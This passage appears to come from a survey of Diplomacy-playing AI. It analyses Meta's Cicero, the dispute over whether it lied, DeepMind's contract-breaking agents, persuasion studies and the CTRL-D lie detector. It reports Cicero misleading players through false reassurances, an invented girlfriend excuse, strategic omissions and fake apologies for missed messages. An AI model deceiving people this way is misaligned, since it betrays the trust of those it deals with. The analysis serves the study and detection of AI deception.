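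By these figures, people still coordinated more with one another than with Cicero, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they preferred it as a partner. But counting support orders misses some of the most valuable things a player can get by talking. If Cicero persuaded England to leave the Channel, or Germany to attack someone else, there might be no support order to count.

### What the simulated games measured

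Cicero's developers couldn't easily repeat the league with parts of the program switched off, so they ran these comparisons in games between programs. Each version played 280 games against six imitation programs, 40 as each country. The developers repeated some of the tests against six Ciceros, but these games took far more computing power.

| Single program | Average score against six imitation programs | Average score against six Ciceros |
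|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Reads messages but sends none | 13.7% | not tested |
| Neither reads nor sends messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Sends more messages, without intents | 52.0% | not tested |
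| Imitation program | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation program that sends more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Imitation program that sends none | 1.1% | not tested |

The version that sent more messages used the league's timing rule. The researchers switched that rule off in the basic version to make the comparison with the imitation program fairer, so the 32.0% comes from a version of Cicero that sent fewer messages than the one that played people.

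Planning improved play. When Cicero and the imitation program both sent messages at their normal rate, Cicero scored more than twice as much, and the value function from self-play helped against both kinds of opponent.

The effect of talking looks even larger. An imitation program with no planner scored 23.6% when it sent many messages, well ahead of a Cicero that had its planner but sent none. If people behaved like these opponents, a Diplomacy player would do best by sending as many messages as possible.

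Bakhtin and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because the imitation programs cooperated with any player who sent many messages, whatever their content. A version's score against these programs rose almost exactly in line with the number of messages it sent.

This explains why Cicero did no worse without intents. Switching off only the nonsense filters had already raised its score to 35.8%. The versions that wrote more scored 50.4% with intents and 52.0% without them, a difference smaller than its margin of error. This test can't measure the value of sensible messages, because nonsense does no harm in it.

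The games against six Ciceros are harder to dismiss, because extra messages hardly swayed those opponents. Yet in those games, a Cicero without intents did as well as one with them. The margin of error is 1.1 points, so intent control probably added no more than two or three points against these opponents.

If England promises support and then orders something else, a human France may refuse to deal with England for the rest of the game. Intent control is useful largely because it prevents such contradictions between promises and orders. Cicero's value function did not account for broken promises, so a simulated Cicero was probably more forgiving than a person.

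The expert ratings in the previous sections show that intents made Cicero's messages fit its plans more often. To test whether this helped Cicero win, the researchers would have had to play a version without intents against people. Dinan, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that controlling the dialogue through intents was "critical to this research", but that the team had tested neither such a version nor a silent one against people.

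It would also have taken a great many games. If single results vary by *s* points around their average, the number of games each version must play before a difference of *d* points reaches two standard errors is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

With *s* = 28, detecting a five-point difference between the versions would take about 250 games each. With 40 games each, only a difference of at least 12 or 13 points would be detectable, slightly more than Cicero's lead over an even share. A difference that large would be possible if, as Dinan expected, players quickly recognised the version without intents as a program and stopped cooperating with it.

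## 2022 to 2024: the dispute over Cicero's honesty and the limits of intent control

Meta's researchers presented Cicero as an honest player in a game where people often lie. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that controlling its messages through planned moves had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI's project page lists honesty among Cicero's strengths. Less than a year later, Park, Goldstein and colleagues called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023). They drew mainly on game logs that Meta had released, so the dispute is mainly about what honesty requires rather than what Cicero wrote.

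### The claim and the charge

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, made a more exact claim in a tweet quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He wrote that the team had designed Cicero to "never intentionally backstab", meaning that all its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time, but that it sometimes changed its plans. His colleagues made similar claims in the MetaAI_Official session on Reddit. Alexander Miller wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie", and Andrew Goff wrote that it "lied" only by accident, when it meant a message and later changed its plan.

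Park and colleagues argue that an honest commitment is one the speaker means when making it and then keeps. Lewis had claimed only that Cicero meant its commitments when it made them. Park and colleagues quote his phrase about backstabbing but take it to mean that Cicero would never attack its allies, which is a stronger claim than he made.

They also write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the human games, but Meta used that subset only to train the model that labelled messages with intents. The language model learned from the human messages in general, including the lies.

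The charge rests on four main examples:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there if anyone attacked. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready.
- In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both sides keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
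- Playing Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to take some safe gains in Turkey and then stab Austria.
- Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and a player asked where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Dinan had posted this exchange on Twitter herself, with a "lol".

The journal Patterns published a version of the paper in 2024. FinTech Weekly carried Meta's reply that Cicero was "purely a research project", that its models could only play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the research in its products. The reply addressed concerns about future uses of the technique, but not whether Cicero had lied.

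Four examples can refute a claim that Cicero never misled anyone. They can't establish how often it did so in 5,277 messages, and Park and colleagues give no count. Two of the four come from a single game, which Cicero won with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say that deception helped it win, but a strong planner might have won that game anyway. (In later games, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), people deceived more than Cicero did.)

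The examples are more useful as tests of intent control, which ties a message to the moves Cicero is planning when it writes. Cicero could still mislead a player in four ways: its message could contradict the plan, the plan could change afterwards, the message could be about something other than moves, or it could leave out what mattered to the player.

### A message that contradicts the plan

The researchers built intent control to prevent this failure. If Cicero was already planning to help Germany into the North Sea when it promised to defend England, the language model did not follow the intent it was given, and the filter missed the contradictory message. In testing, the filter caught about two-thirds of contradictions. A better language model or a better filter would make such cases rarer.

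Park and colleagues read the conversations, but nobody can tell from the messages alone whether this happened, because they don't show what Cicero was planning at each moment.

A promise like this may have come from the training data. Suppose a human playing France had arranged with Germany to attack England, then reassured England. The intent model labelled the reassurance using all of France's conversations, which pointed to opposite moves. If it predicted the attack, it would have labelled the reassurance with the attack. The language model would then have had an example of reassuring a victim while planning to attack. The researchers filtered likely lies out of the intent model's own training data, but that didn't remove them from the messages it later labelled. They report no separate result for double-dealing, so the size of this problem is unknown.

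### A plan that changes after an honest message

Intent control does not make Cicero keep a promise after sending it. The planner makes a new plan after every message, and an honest promise can make betrayal more attractive.

Suppose Cicero is deciding whether to attack Germany. Staying put is worth a final score of 15%. Attacking is worth 18% if Germany leaves its border open and 12% if Germany defends, so if *q* is the probability of an open border, attacking is worth (12 + 6*q*)%. At first Cicero puts *q* at 0.4, which makes attacking worth 14.4%, so it plans to stay put and truthfully tells Germany so. Germany replies that in that case it will send its army east. Cicero then raises *q* to 0.8, which makes attacking worth 16.8%, so it now plans to attack.

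Cicero did have a slight preference for moves that fitted its conversations, through the term λ log τ(*a*) with λ = 0.003. To outweigh a gain of 1.8 percentage points, the conversation would have to make staying put more than

$$e^{0.018/0.003} = e^{6} \approx 400$$

times as likely as attacking. With λ ten times as high, a ratio of about 1.8 would be enough. But τ is a prediction of what people do after such a conversation, and people break promises too, so a stronger anchor would make Cicero about as faithful as the players it imitated. It would also make Cicero copy their weaker moves.

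Gwern, a writer quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, saw this possibility early. He argued that honesty is a property of a whole system, and that many honest components can together produce deceptive actions. He suspected that training had built hidden manipulation into Cicero's value estimates. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that the language model took no part in that training. But the example with Germany shows that the effect doesn't depend on training. It requires only a planner that expects its partner to trust it and can later revise its plan.

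Cicero's planner could not plan this trap in advance, because it estimated the value of a message by assuming that Cicero would go on to play its current plan. In the example, that plan is to stay put, which is worth 15% wherever Germany's army goes, so the planner adds no value to a message for luring the army away. The planner never searched for the kind of sequence that Park and colleagues describe, in which Cicero plans ahead to build a fake alliance and leave its victim undefended. If Cicero followed such a sequence, either the language model had learned the pattern from human players who lied, or the planner had happened to produce it one step at a time.

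Park and colleagues say that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England. But Cicero could have dropped the plan while talking to England and returned to it a few messages later.

*We need to talk about Cicero* finds this reading technically possible but an absurd way to think about deception, since something that reverses every few seconds is hardly an intention. It also points out that, at the end, Cicero told Germany that England thought it had Cicero's support. Cicero's own message had given England this false belief, and Cicero was about to take advantage of it.

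The same critique compares two people who each agree to share a flat with someone and then get a job in another town. One tells the prospective flatmate immediately, while the other says nothing for weeks. Both changed their minds, but only the first behaved honestly. Cicero had no rule that made it warn a player when it dropped a plan it had told them about. Such a rule was feasible, because the program could compare its new orders with the intents behind its earlier messages. The rule would also have given many victims time to defend themselves.

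### What a list of orders cannot express

An intent is a list of orders, but players talk about much else. A promise to keep an area as a demilitarised zone (DMZ) can only partly be expressed as orders. Such a promise normally lasts for several turns, but an intent went no further than the next turn with movement. Staying out is also the absence of an order, so any plan that happens to send no unit into the area this turn is consistent with the promise, even if the planner would send one there next turn. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a reader's suggestion that a sentence such as "I will keep Gal a DMZ" (Gal is Galicia) may not have worked as a commitment at all, but only have been what successful players tend to write in that position.

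The motive Cicero gave Russia may have been true, because the planner could well have predicted a Russian attack and moved first. But the language model never received any such prediction. The Russian half of the intent it received was a move that Cicero wanted Russia to make. The model wrote the kind of reason a person gives after a stab, and the program never checked that reason against the planner's calculation.

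Cicero invented the girlfriend in a conversation about an absence. The accuracy of its reply did not depend on any set of orders, so a filter for messages that make the planned move less likely had no basis for blocking it. The researchers also had a block list for invented personal details. It included "internet", so it would have blocked an excuse about an internet connection, but it did not block one about a phone call to a girlfriend.

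Better intents would not have helped with that reply. The language model had no information about the server failure, and a truthful answer would have revealed that the player was a program, which the researchers had chosen to conceal. They could have prevented such replies by limiting Cicero to messages about orders, much as the older DAIDE programs used only a formal language. But other players would then have easily recognised Cicero as a program, and it would have lost most of what made it a full-press player.

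### Leaving out the attack

Cicero's messages could fit its plan without telling a player that it was about to attack one of their centres. Intent control could not prevent such omissions, and the developers deliberately made them more common with the value filter, which removed the announcements of an attack that would most hurt Cicero's position. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where players should not reveal that they are about to play rock. Brown acknowledges the issue in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. "Deception exists on a spectrum," he says, and the team filtered out the most extreme forms while leaving Cicero free to omit information strategically.

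Goff gives a slightly different account in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*. He says that Cicero performed better even when it told a player that it was attacking them, and that it usually answered direct questions honestly. He adds that it learned on its own not to volunteer information. That may be partly true, since the people it imitated seldom announce their attacks, but the Science paper describes a filter designed to keep it from volunteering information. The paper also reports no games comparing a version of Cicero that disclosed its plans with one that withheld them.

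### Two definitions of deception

Under the traditional definition, which Park and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, lying means saying something you believe is false in order to make the listener believe it. Deception in this sense requires an intention to mislead, though not always a false statement. Miller and Goff relied on this definition when they said that Cicero did not intentionally lie.

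Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. They chose this wording to avoid having to settle whether a program has beliefs or desires before asking whether it misleads people. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition from research on animal signals, another field where it is hard to know what the deceiver is thinking.

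Applying the first definition to Cicero requires treating something in the program as an intention. The most natural candidate is a selection step, so that Cicero intends an effect if it chooses a message because of that effect. The two definitions then apply as follows.

| Case | Deception as intentional misleading | Deception as systematic false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to defend the North Sea | Not if Cicero was planning to keep it when it wrote; unclear otherwise | Yes, if Cicero regularly reassured players and then attacked them |
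| Demilitarised zone | Probably not, because the planner did not consider the promise beyond the next turn | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reason given to Russia | No, because nothing selected the reason for its effect | Unclear, because the reason may have been true |
| The girlfriend | Almost certainly not | Yes, because the language model often invented personal details |
| Attack left out of a friendly message | Arguably yes, because the value filter judged messages by how the victim would react | Yes, if the victim took the message as a sign of safety |

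The girlfriend excuse is the most obvious falsehood in the table, but it is also the weakest case of intentional deception. Park and colleagues disagree, arguing in an appendix that a system has goals if attributing goals to it is a powerful way to explain its behaviour, and that Cicero made the excuse to win by building trust. But we know how the program worked, and a simpler explanation is that the language model had learned what people say when they come back late. It would have produced much the same excuse whether or not trust was useful. The value filter could in theory have removed a colder reply and kept the excuse, but it seldom acted and removed only the worst candidates.

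Cicero came closest to intending to mislead when it left a planned attack out of its messages, even though those messages may have contained no false statements. Its value filter discarded messages because they were likely to prompt a good defence.

The broader definition is also difficult to apply, because the word "systematic" requires a pattern. For broken promises, the evidence in *AI Deception* is a handful of selected conversations. Meta's paper has better evidence for omissions and invented details. It describes a filter that encouraged omissions and a block list that the team needed because Cicero invented details.

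The second definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on such a program, because England loses the North Sea whether Cicero lied or changed its plan. But the difference matters a lot to someone trying to repair the program, because a stricter filter would help with a contradiction but not with a change of plan.

### Honesty outside the score

Neither Cicero's expected score nor its small bonus for humanlike moves measured whether it had told the truth or kept its word. The only honesty rule applied when the planner passed its moves to the language model, and it required the moves in the intent to be the ones Cicero was really planning.

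The developers adopted the rule for practical reasons. Brown told Popular Science that early versions were more deceptive and did quite poorly. Adam Lerer, another member of the team, wrote that they abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later, the same reason Brown gives in his Stanford lecture. Goff told Vice that Cicero learned that lies are a poor strategy, "just like the best human players". Lerer's explanation fits the design better, because no part of the training rewarded Cicero for telling the truth, and the developers made the decision after watching it lie badly.

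The advantage of such a rule is that the planner could not send the language model a move it did not plan to play, however much a false promise might have gained. But the rule covers only the moves sent to the language model. The planner still chose its moves to maximize its score, so it broke earlier promises when keeping them would have lowered that score, and the value filter hid plans when revealing them would have hurt Cicero's position.

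Lerer's reason also makes the rule look temporary. If honesty is the best policy for a planner that can't work out when lying would help it win, a developer who cares only about winning would drop the rule once the planner could work that out.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

DeepMind's researchers were taking a different approach to the same problem. On 6 December 2022, three days before the issue of *Science* with the Cicero paper, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a study in which programs were free to break their word but could face retaliation from other programs.

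They started with no-press programs that had learned from human games and then improved through self-play. Instead of negotiating in English, the programs could make contracts that covered only the coming turn. In one version, two players could agree to peace, which barred them from attacking each other's units or entering each other's centres. In the other, each player could propose an exact set of moves for both sides, and they made a deal only if both then picked the same proposal from all those on offer.

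To find good proposals, a program simulated the next turn under many possible deals and compared them with having no deal. It looked for the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. For example, a deal that gains the players 2 and 3 points (a product of 6) is better than one that gains them 4 and 1 (a product of 4). A one-sided deal scores badly, and the other player would probably refuse it.

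When contracts were binding, programs that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as those that didn't with contracts that specified exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts.

The researchers then let some programs break their contracts. The most effective of these, the Conditional Deviator, agreed to a contract, assumed that its partner would keep it, and looked for its own best move, even if that move broke the contract. It won two or three times as often as the programs that kept their contracts.

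Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refused all further deals with a player who had broken one. Sanctioning Agents went further and tried to make the offender lose. After a breach by player *j*, a Sanctioning Agent *i* stopped maximising its own chance of winning, *V<sub>i</sub>*, and instead maximised

$$V_i - \alpha V_j, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

for the rest of the game. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20% chance of winning and the offender with 25%, while another would leave them with 18% and 15%. The first scores −5 and the second +3, so the agent gives up two points of its own to cost the offender ten.

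Both defences cut the advantage of breaking contracts. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won much more often than Conditional Deviators.

To test an agent that chose when to cheat, the researchers built a Learned Deviator. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. They tried many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each, and kept the most successful pair. In every game, one Learned Deviator played against six Sanctioning Agents.

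| Best Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The threat of punishment made a program with no commitment to honesty keep almost all its agreements. But its few breaches came late and often decided the game, so the threat did not make the program trustworthy when it mattered most. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also tend to keep their promises until one crucial betrayal near the end.

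Punishing cheaters also lowers the punisher's own chances of winning, especially when many players cheat. An agent that cares only about winning would therefore have a reason to leave the punishing to others. The researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is nearly, but not fully, stable, and that learning could gradually erode it. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help keep it stable.

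These agents had an easier task than a person playing against Cicero. A contract lists moves, so a program can detect a breach by comparing the list with the moves played. This defence works equally well whether the offender lied or changed its mind. But it doesn't protect against omissions or invented excuses, because neither breaks a contract.

Punishment would not have deterred Cicero either. The Learned Deviator kept its agreements because the researchers had tuned it over thousands of games in which breaking them had consequences. Cicero's value function ignored conversations, so its planner would have broken a promise for a small gain, faced retaliation on the next turn, and been just as likely to break another promise. To respond to the threat of retaliation, it would have needed to predict how a betrayal would hurt it later in the game, and with that ability it could also have identified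 when betrayal was safe.

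## 2024 and 2025: new games that separated tactics from persuasion

The 2022 league did not show how much of Cicero's success came from persuading people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured persuasion directly in 24 full-press games between people and copies of Cicero, which Meta had released as open source. Researchers from four universities ran the games, and the people spent more than 200 hours playing.

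Each game had two to four people, and Cicero played all the other powers. Over the 24 games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, including Reddit and a Discord server, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, and games typically ended after 14 main turns, or seven game years.

Unlike Cicero's opponents in the league, these players knew beforehand that they would face a program, and they guessed during the game which opponents were human. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the moves they were planning. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. The researchers logged Cicero's planned moves from its intents.

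### From a message to a broken promise

To compare what players wrote with what they did, the researchers used abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. They added terms for Diplomacy actions, such as betraying a player or setting up a demilitarised zone. Annotators coded 8,878 passages from earlier human games, and about half of the passages contained nothing about moves. The researchers then trained a parser on these annotations to code new messages automatically.

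In one example, England tells Germany that a German fleet in Sweden could take St Petersburg from Russia, and adds, "I will support you there." The message doesn't name any units, but the board shows that England's fleet in Norway would support a German fleet moving from the Skagerrak to Sweden. If Germany agrees, the parser records the move to Sweden as England's suggestion and Germany's commitment.

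A commitment counts as broken if the move is missing from the player's final orders. If *m* is the move that a message suggests to player *j*, persuasion requires

$$m \in A^{j}_{\text{final}} \quad \text{and} \quad m \notin A^{j}_{\text{initial}}$$

where the two sets are *j*'s final orders and the orders *j* was planning before anyone wrote. The table applies both rules to the German fleet, assuming that Germany agreed to England's suggestion.

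| Germany's plan before talking | Germany's final order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the North Sea | Move to Sweden | England persuaded Germany |
| Move to Sweden | Move to Sweden | Germany kept its word, but England did not change its plan |
| Move to the North Sea | Attack England in Norway | Germany broke its commitment |
| Move to the North Sea | Move to Denmark, to defend against France | Germany broke its commitment |

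In the last row, Germany may have meant what it said and later changed its mind. The researchers still count this as a form of deception if Germany doesn't tell England, because England may act on the old promise. The measure therefore covers changes of plan that intent control did nothing to prevent.

### Twenty wins out of 24

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which the researchers take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But it held 59% of the seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have been expected to win about 14 games and would have had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. It won from 20 of its 99 seats (20%), while people won from at most 4 of their 69 (6%).

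The table shows the average number of centres at the end of the game.

| Power | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

Cicero did better with every power, though barely with Italy. Some of these averages come from very few games, since people played England only five times.

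Cicero also had an advantage it lacked in the league, because each game contained three to five copies of it and most of a person's opponents shared the same habits. The no-press experiments had shown how badly an outsider can do among copies of one program. These games are good evidence that Cicero outplays people when several copies of it are playing, but they don't show that a single Cicero would beat six people by the same margin.

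### Who persuaded whom

People and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded more often.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% |

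People were about twice as likely to adopt a suggestion from another person as one from Cicero. But Cicero sent people so many messages that, at these rates, it would have persuaded them roughly 60 times over the 24 games, compared with about 40 times for people persuading one another.

The difference in success rates is probably too large to be chance, but the quality of Cicero's messages may not fully explain it. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs, and may have turned down good suggestions because they seemed to come from one. The gap might have been smaller in the league, where nobody had been warned.

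Cicero was also hard to persuade, which is unsurprising because its planner gives up very little expected score to match what was said in a conversation. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". This may frustrate its partners, but it also protects Cicero from bad requests.

### Lies, suspicions and recognition

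Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, but the automatic count is rough. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they found 28 broken commitments. The detector had caught 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 other messages. False alarms on 0.4% of messages are a serious problem when Cicero's rate is only 0.8%. People still seem less reliable than Cicero if the detector makes errors equally often for both, but the researchers don't report separate error rates. The persuasion count is more accurate, with 81% of its detections correct and 72% of real cases found.

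Players labeled 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another. They labeled 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of those to other people, so they lied to Cicero between two and three times as often, not six times as the paper's percentages suggest.

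The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed, largely correctly, that it didn't hold grudges.

People also suspected Cicero more often, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions were rarely correct. Recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that people told one another, and wrongly suspected 157 other messages.

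Lies and broken commitments rarely overlapped. In a sample from four games, senders had marked 75 messages as lies. Experts who compared messages with moves judged only three of these deceptive, along with 13 that the senders had not marked. People often lied about friendships and alliances, which the move-based count can't detect, and some of the promises they broke had been honest when they made them.

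*More Victories, Less Cooperation* also concludes that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist. Its evidence is an F-score, which combines the share of a player's Cicero labels that are correct with the share of Ciceros the player finds. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But in a game with three people and four Ciceros, a player who labelled all six opponents as Cicero would score 0.8. The rise shows that players were learning something, but a final score of 0.81 is weak evidence that they could reliably tell people and programs apart. The difference between how often they lied to people and how often they lied to Cicero is more convincing evidence.

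Meta had said that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. In 52% of the 42 responses to the survey after these games, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while in 31% they disagreed that they had been able to make plans with other players. In about half, they disagreed that they had enjoyed talking with the AIs. Players who know they are talking to a program may judge it more harshly, so these results don't prove that the league's players felt the same way.

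### Influence that the count misses

The definition counts a message as persuasive only when the recipient adds a move named in it. It misses messages that talk a neighbour out of an attack or stop an ally from leaving. It can also count a coincidence as persuasion, since Germany might move to Sweden because of something Russia wrote instead. The detector looks back only one message, so it often misses deals that players reach through a long discussion.

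In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, Markus Zijlstra from Cicero's team describes a form of influence that the count would miss. When Cicero planned something a partner would dislike, its filters sometimes rejected every message it drafted, so it sent nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not seeing the partner's message in time and claim it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero tried it repeatedly on the same player.

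Such an apology doesn't mention a future move, so it counts as neither persuasion nor a broken commitment. But it could preserve an alliance after Cicero had gained from letting the partner down. Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned the excuse from people, who often say this after a silence. He doesn't say how often it happened, so the 10.9% success rate could understate Cicero's influence by a little or a lot.

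### Did Cicero need to persuade people?

The researchers also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three that could send messages wrote normally in 60 games, sent only messages about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the other 60.

Sending only messages about game actions did best, but it added only 0.2 centres compared with sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The recipients in these games were all Ciceros, which were hard to persuade, and people might have reacted very differently to random messages. USC Viterbi's article nevertheless treats the small effect of messages as a sign that negotiation contributed little to Cicero's success.

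Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues also separated moves from messages, by turning Cicero into an adviser (*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, 2024). On each turn of 12 games with 41 people, they randomly gave a player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players gained slightly more centres with move advice and did best with both kinds. They did worse with message advice alone.

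The players could ignore the advice, and mostly did. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the move suggestions and 6.3% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. The effects on centres were small, so the results are modest evidence that Cicero's moves were more useful than its messages. The better result with both kinds of advice may mean the messages helped when players could see the moves behind them.

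Talk may still matter in Diplomacy. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games from webDiplomacy. Players who discussed moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more centres that year, with correlations of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18. Winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. The correlations are weak, and players who are doing well may have more to discuss, but the pattern fits the usual view that good players negotiate a lot.

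Cicero seems to have won mainly through its predictions and moves, while cooperating enough to benefit from some deals. The evidence doesn't show that it had to be unusually persuasive to win. Whether it had to persuade people at all is still unknown, because finding out would take full-press games between people and a silent Cicero. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* planned five to ten games against people with Cicero limited to messages about moves, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

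Cicero could predict people fairly well without being very persuasive. Its weak persuasion is also limited evidence about how persuasive newer language models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI persuaders did better than human experts. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 succeeded with 66% of its human targets, compared with 45% for human persuaders. Yet o3 did no better than chance against a rational program when it had to discover the program's information and preferences for itself, which suggests that it could persuade people without that kind of planning.

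### Using Cicero's value function to detect lies

Cicero's planner could also help a person decide whether to trust an offer. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CTRL-D, a lie detector that uses Cicero's value function to work out who would gain if a proposal were a trick.

Suppose one player asks another for certain moves and promises certain moves in return. The recipient can accept, or refuse and follow their own plan. The sender can keep the promise or break it. If *R* is the recipient's expected final score and *S* is the sender's, CTRL-D calculates

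$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{refuse}, \text{keep})\\
\text{switch} &= R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{accept}, \text{break})\\
\text{edge} &= S(\text{accept}, \text{break}) - S(\text{refuse}, \text{break})
\end{aligned}$$

The bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting an honest offer. The switch is what the recipient would lose if the sender broke the promise, and the edge is what the sender would gain from the recipient believing it.

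In the paper's example, Austria asks its ally Italy to support an Austrian unit holding Serbia against Turkey. Italy could attack Vienna instead, and Austria could use the opportunity to attack Trieste.

| Quantity | Comparison | Difference in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy supports Serbia instead of attacking Vienna, and Austria keeps its word | 5.4 points for Italy |
| Switch | Italy supports Serbia, and Austria keeps its word instead of attacking Trieste | 10.2 points for Italy |
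| Edge | Austria attacks Trieste, and Italy supports Serbia instead of attacking Vienna | 1.1 points for Austria |

The offer looks attractive to Italy, but Italy would lose a lot if Austria were lying. CTRL-D gives these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to a small neural network, which estimates the probability of a lie.

The training and test messages came from 12 human games that Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected in 2020 for *It Takes Two to Lie*. Senders marked their own lies, and recipients marked the messages they suspected. Of the 1,000 test messages, 80 were lies.

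| Method | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies that it caught |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Human recipients | 25.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether the message was deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing the message with Cicero's predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Fixed thresholds for bait, switch and edge | 14.0% | 42.9% |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It caught about as many lies as human recipients did and made far fewer false accusations. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could turn into moves, and the parser made mistakes on the other 20. Correcting those mistakes by hand raised the share of lies caught to 30%.

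When warnings relied only on fixed thresholds for the three numbers from Cicero's value function, six out of seven were false. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report a version of their network that used only the wording, so it isn't clear how much the value function added.

The researchers also ran CTRL-D on a larger set of webDiplomacy messages without lie labels, and reviewers checked its warnings against the senders' final orders. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and 72.7% of those warnings were correct. They have not yet tested whether the warnings help people during a game. They also point out that work on detecting deception could help future systems hide it. A dishonest planner could use the same calculation to find offers with an attractive bait and a large edge.

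## 2025 and 2026: general language models play without a separate planner

Meta's researchers trained or designed every main part of Cicero for Diplomacy. By 2025, general language models could play the full-press game from a written description of the board, without training for it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software, which they call a harness, that lets almost any such model take part. The harness turns the position into text, carries messages between the players, and passes each model's orders to the game.

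Other researchers were still training programs specifically for Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues mention Richelieu, which improved through self-play, and DipLLM, which needed only light fine-tuning. Their own harness uses models as the developers released them, including some small enough to run on a home computer.

### A board made of words

The harness describes each unit's surroundings. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the neighbouring regions, an Austrian fleet in Trieste that could support or contest a move there, and routes to the nearest foreign units and supply centres. The model also receives the results of earlier turns, its own goals and a private diary.

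A turn then goes as follows:

1. The models write to one another, privately or to everyone. In the main tests they have three rounds of messages per turn.
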